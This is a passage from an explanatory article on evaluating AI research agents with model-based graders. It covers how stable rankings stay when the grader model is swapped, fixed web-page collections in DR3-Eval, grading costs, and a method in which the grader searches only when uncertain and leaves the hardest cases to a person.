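Ben Avraham and colleagues tested whether DREAM depends on its underlying model by replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with DeepSeek-V3.2 and with Kimi-K2.5. The three research agents ranked in the same order on five of the six measures. On writing quality, both replacements exactly reversed Claude's ranking, although the scores Claude gave the three agents had differed by less than a point.

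The test is reassuring but weak, because three agents can be ranked in only six ways and some of the gaps were very large. For instance, Tongyi's agent cited nothing on these questions, so any competent grader would put it last for citations. The scores were much less stable than the ranking. Claude gave LangChain's agent 53 for reasoning and DeepSeek gave it 68, so whether it met a pass mark of 60 would depend on the grader.

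Claude showed no consistent sign of favoring Smolagents' agent, which also ran on a Claude model. Claude ranked it last for writing, but scored it 10 points above LangChain's agent for reasoning, compared with leads of 4 and 6 points from the other graders.

Xie, Xiong and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test in *DR3-Eval*, with six models being graded. Rankings from three alternative graders had an average correlation of 0.92 with the original grader's ranking, about what swapping two adjacent models would give. The researchers suspect the remaining differences arose because graders favored models from their own series.

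### A web that keeps changing

Two runs of the same grader can differ because the web has changed. Badshah and colleagues repeated their searches after about three months, for 2,000 questions from each of TriviaQA and HotpotQA. On average, only one or two of the top three pages were the same. Most of these questions have answers that don't change, so the grader could usually find equivalent evidence elsewhere. For a question about something like the TikTok deadline, the answer would change too.

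*DR3-Eval* avoids this problem by giving each of its 100 tasks a fixed collection of web pages, about 465 on average in the largest version. The agent being tested searches this collection instead of the web. Xie and colleagues built each task in four steps:

1. Volunteers supplied real documents, images, recordings or other files on a topic.
2. A model used the files to write search terms, some leading to useful evidence and others to irrelevant material.
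3. The researchers downloaded the search results and sorted them into supporting pages, irrelevant pages and misleading ones, such as those that were outdated or one-sided.
4. They wrote the question last, so that the files and the supporting pages together contained its answer.

Only 100 of 280 candidate tasks passed the checks. The researchers rejected 105 because they had several plausible interpretations or no unique solution, and 75 because they were too easy.

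With fixed pages, scores were nearly repeatable. Three models' total scores had standard deviations of 0.8 to 1.3 points out of 100 across three runs. Some variation remains because the models don't always give the same output.

Xie and colleagues also let two models search the live web for some of the English tasks. Overall scores barely changed, from 48.3 to 48.0 for Qwen3-235B and from 57.1 to 57.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the researchers conclude that the fixed collection is a reliable substitute for the web. But the share of necessary sources that Qwen3-235B cited fell from 36.3% to 28.0%, even though the researchers describe this measure as particularly consistent. Two models are also too few to show that agents would rank the same in both settings.

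A fixed collection can't include new events or good sources that nobody saved. It also doesn't work for grading reports on a user's own question or reports from a commercial agent that can only use its own search engine. The accuracy check in *DR3-Eval* measures only citation faithfulness, so a claim that repeats one of the deliberately outdated pages would pass, though the report could still lose marks for missing the right information.

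A live search can find the current TikTok deadline, but nobody can repeat the search exactly a month later. If developers save the pages that the grader reads, along with the date, other people can check whether a verdict followed from its evidence, though not whether a different search would have found better evidence.

### What grading costs

Ben Avraham and colleagues say that DREAM is slower and more expensive than a static grader but don't give figures. Some figures are available from other studies. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with text and images, used about 35 model calls to grade each report. *DRBench Pro* recorded the cost of producing a report. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compared a language model with experts at checking single facts.

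| Task | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Grading a report in *MMDeepResearch-Bench* | $0.36 | 163 seconds (median) |
| Writing a report with OpenAI's o3 Deep Research | $2.13 | not given |
| Writing a report with Perplexity's research agent | $0.56 | not given |
| Writing a report with Qwen's research agent | $0.21 | not given |
| Checking one fact with a language model | about $0.003 | about 2 seconds |
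| Checking one fact with an expert | $4.30 | about 6 minutes |

The figures come from different tasks and models, so they allow only a rough comparison. At $0.36, grading would cost a sixth as much as writing the report with OpenAI's agent but more than writing it with Qwen's. Grading also took almost six minutes or longer for one report in ten. Neither the price nor the time matters much for a benchmark of 140 tasks, which costs about $50 per agent to grade. But a developer grading 100,000 reports during training would pay $36,000 at the same rate.

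Checking every claim thoroughly could cost far more. *DeepFact*'s checker can run up to ten searches per claim, so a report with 100 claims could require 1,000. The model that summarizes the documents costs a fifth as much as the main one per unit of text.

Preparing the criteria can also cost more than writing a report. *DRBench Pro* spent $1,293 on building the graphs of linked facts behind its 144 questions, or about $9 per question. That comes to about 56 cents per report when divided among the 16 agents it tested. DREAM's criteria also cost less per report when more agents answer the same question.

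### Searching only when the grader is unsure

Tools made graders slightly worse on easy code, which graders already judged correctly almost every time without them. A grader could therefore avoid some errors and costs by using tools only when it needs them. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, by Badshah and colleagues, has the grader answer from memory if it is confident, search if it isn't, and leave the case to a person if it is still unsure.

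The grader's uncertainty comes from p, the probability that the model assigns to the verdict "true":

U = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

With natural logarithms, U is 0.06 when p is 0.99 and 0.61 when p is 0.70. It peaks at 0.69 when p is 0.50. Some commercial models don't provide access to these probabilities, so this version of the method can't be used with them.

The developer then chooses the highest acceptable error rate, α, and uses labeled examples to set one uncertainty limit for verdicts from memory and another for verdicts after a search:

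1. The grader judges every example both ways.
2. A program tries many pairs of limits. For each pair, it counts how many verdicts the grader would give and how many would be wrong.
3. From these counts it calculates an upper bound on the true error rate, with 95% confidence.
4. Among the pairs whose bound is no higher than α, it picks the one that lets the grader judge the most cases.

Suppose α is 20% and one pair of limits yields 600 verdicts, 90 of them wrong. The observed error rate is 15% and the upper bound is about 18%, so the pair is acceptable. Another pair yields only 40 verdicts, six of them wrong. The observed error rate is again 15%, but with so few verdicts the upper bound is about 27%, so the program rejects that pair.

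For any pair of limits fixed in advance, the guarantee is

P(R ≤ bound) ≥ 0.95,

where R is the true error rate among the verdicts the grader gives. If the bound is no higher than α, the developer can be 95% confident that R isn't either. But the program doesn't fix the pair in advance. It searches for the best-looking one, which may look good partly by luck. A stricter version of the method corrects for this search and keeps the guarantee, at a high price on the harder question sets. The table shows the share of its own answers that Qwen3-8B could judge with α at 20%.

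| Question set | Main version | Strict version |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 100% | 93% |
| PopQA | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 74% | 30% |
| Natural Questions | 82% | 5% |

Badshah and colleagues used the main version for their headline results. The average error rate stayed at or below α in all 32 combinations of grader, subject and question set they tested. They also argue that the strict correction is far more cautious than necessary, because neighboring pairs of limits accept almost the same cases. So the main version seems to work well in practice, but it doesn't have the full mathematical guarantee.

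The guarantee also depends on several assumptions:

- The labeled examples and the new cases must be independent and come from the same source. Claims in a research report often depend on one another, so 1,000 claims from 20 reports may provide much less information than 1,000 separate questions.
- The task, the grader and the subject must stay the same. A developer who updates the agent has to set the limits again.
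- Changes to the web must not raise the error rate after a search. When Badshah and colleagues applied the old limits to search results from three months later, the average error rate stayed below α.
- The labels must be right. In the main experiments, a small language model produced them by comparing each answer with a reference. When the researchers required an exact match instead, the share of Natural Questions answers that Qwen3-14B could judge fell from 56% to zero, with α at 15%.

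Even if all of these hold, a low error rate doesn't mean that the grader catches errors. If 85% of an agent's claims are true, a grader that approves everything has a 15% error rate, which satisfies a 20% limit. Anyone using the method on research reports would need a separate limit on false claims that the grader approves.

Search made the graders more accurate. Before any limits applied, it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy in grading its own answers by 13 to 44 points, depending on the question set. The gain was only 3 to 16 points on answers from the stronger Llama-3.1-70B.

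It is less clear how much of the increase in cases judged came from the evidence. As a check, the researchers gave Qwen3-8B the instructions for judging with search results but left the results out. With α at 20%, the model could judge 5% of HotpotQA answers from memory alone, 57% with the new instructions and no results, and 74% with real results. About three-quarters of the gain therefore required no evidence. The researchers write that versions without search reached at most 7%, but this version reached 57% without search results. The new instructions may have changed how the model expressed its uncertainty more than what it knew.

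A better measure of uncertainty can also help. With an add-on trained to predict whether its verdicts were correct, the grading model could judge 44% of HotpotQA answers, up from 4%, with α at 10%.

The method saves the fewest searches where a research report is likely to need them most. With α at 20%, Qwen3-14B settled about 45% of TriviaQA cases from memory, but all the graders relied mostly on search for HotpotQA and Natural Questions.

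People would also have to deal with the remaining cases, a step that Badshah and colleagues didn't test. If Qwen3-8B handled a report's 100 claims as it handled its own HotpotQA answers, it would leave 26 for a person. At six minutes and $4.30 each, they would take about 2.6 hours and cost $112, far more than the automatic grading. With Llama-3.1-70B as the subject, 53 claims would remain.

A grader that searches only when it is unsure can also be confidently wrong. In one example, Qwen3-14B described it as "a well-documented fact" that Steve Carell voiced a character in *SpongeBob SquarePants*, until search results showed that it was Johnny Depp. A grader that confidently recalls the January 2025 TikTok deadline might never search for a newer one. Labeled examples from before the change wouldn't reveal the problem, because the old answer was still right then. Requiring a search for claims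 about anything current would be safer, however confident the grader is.
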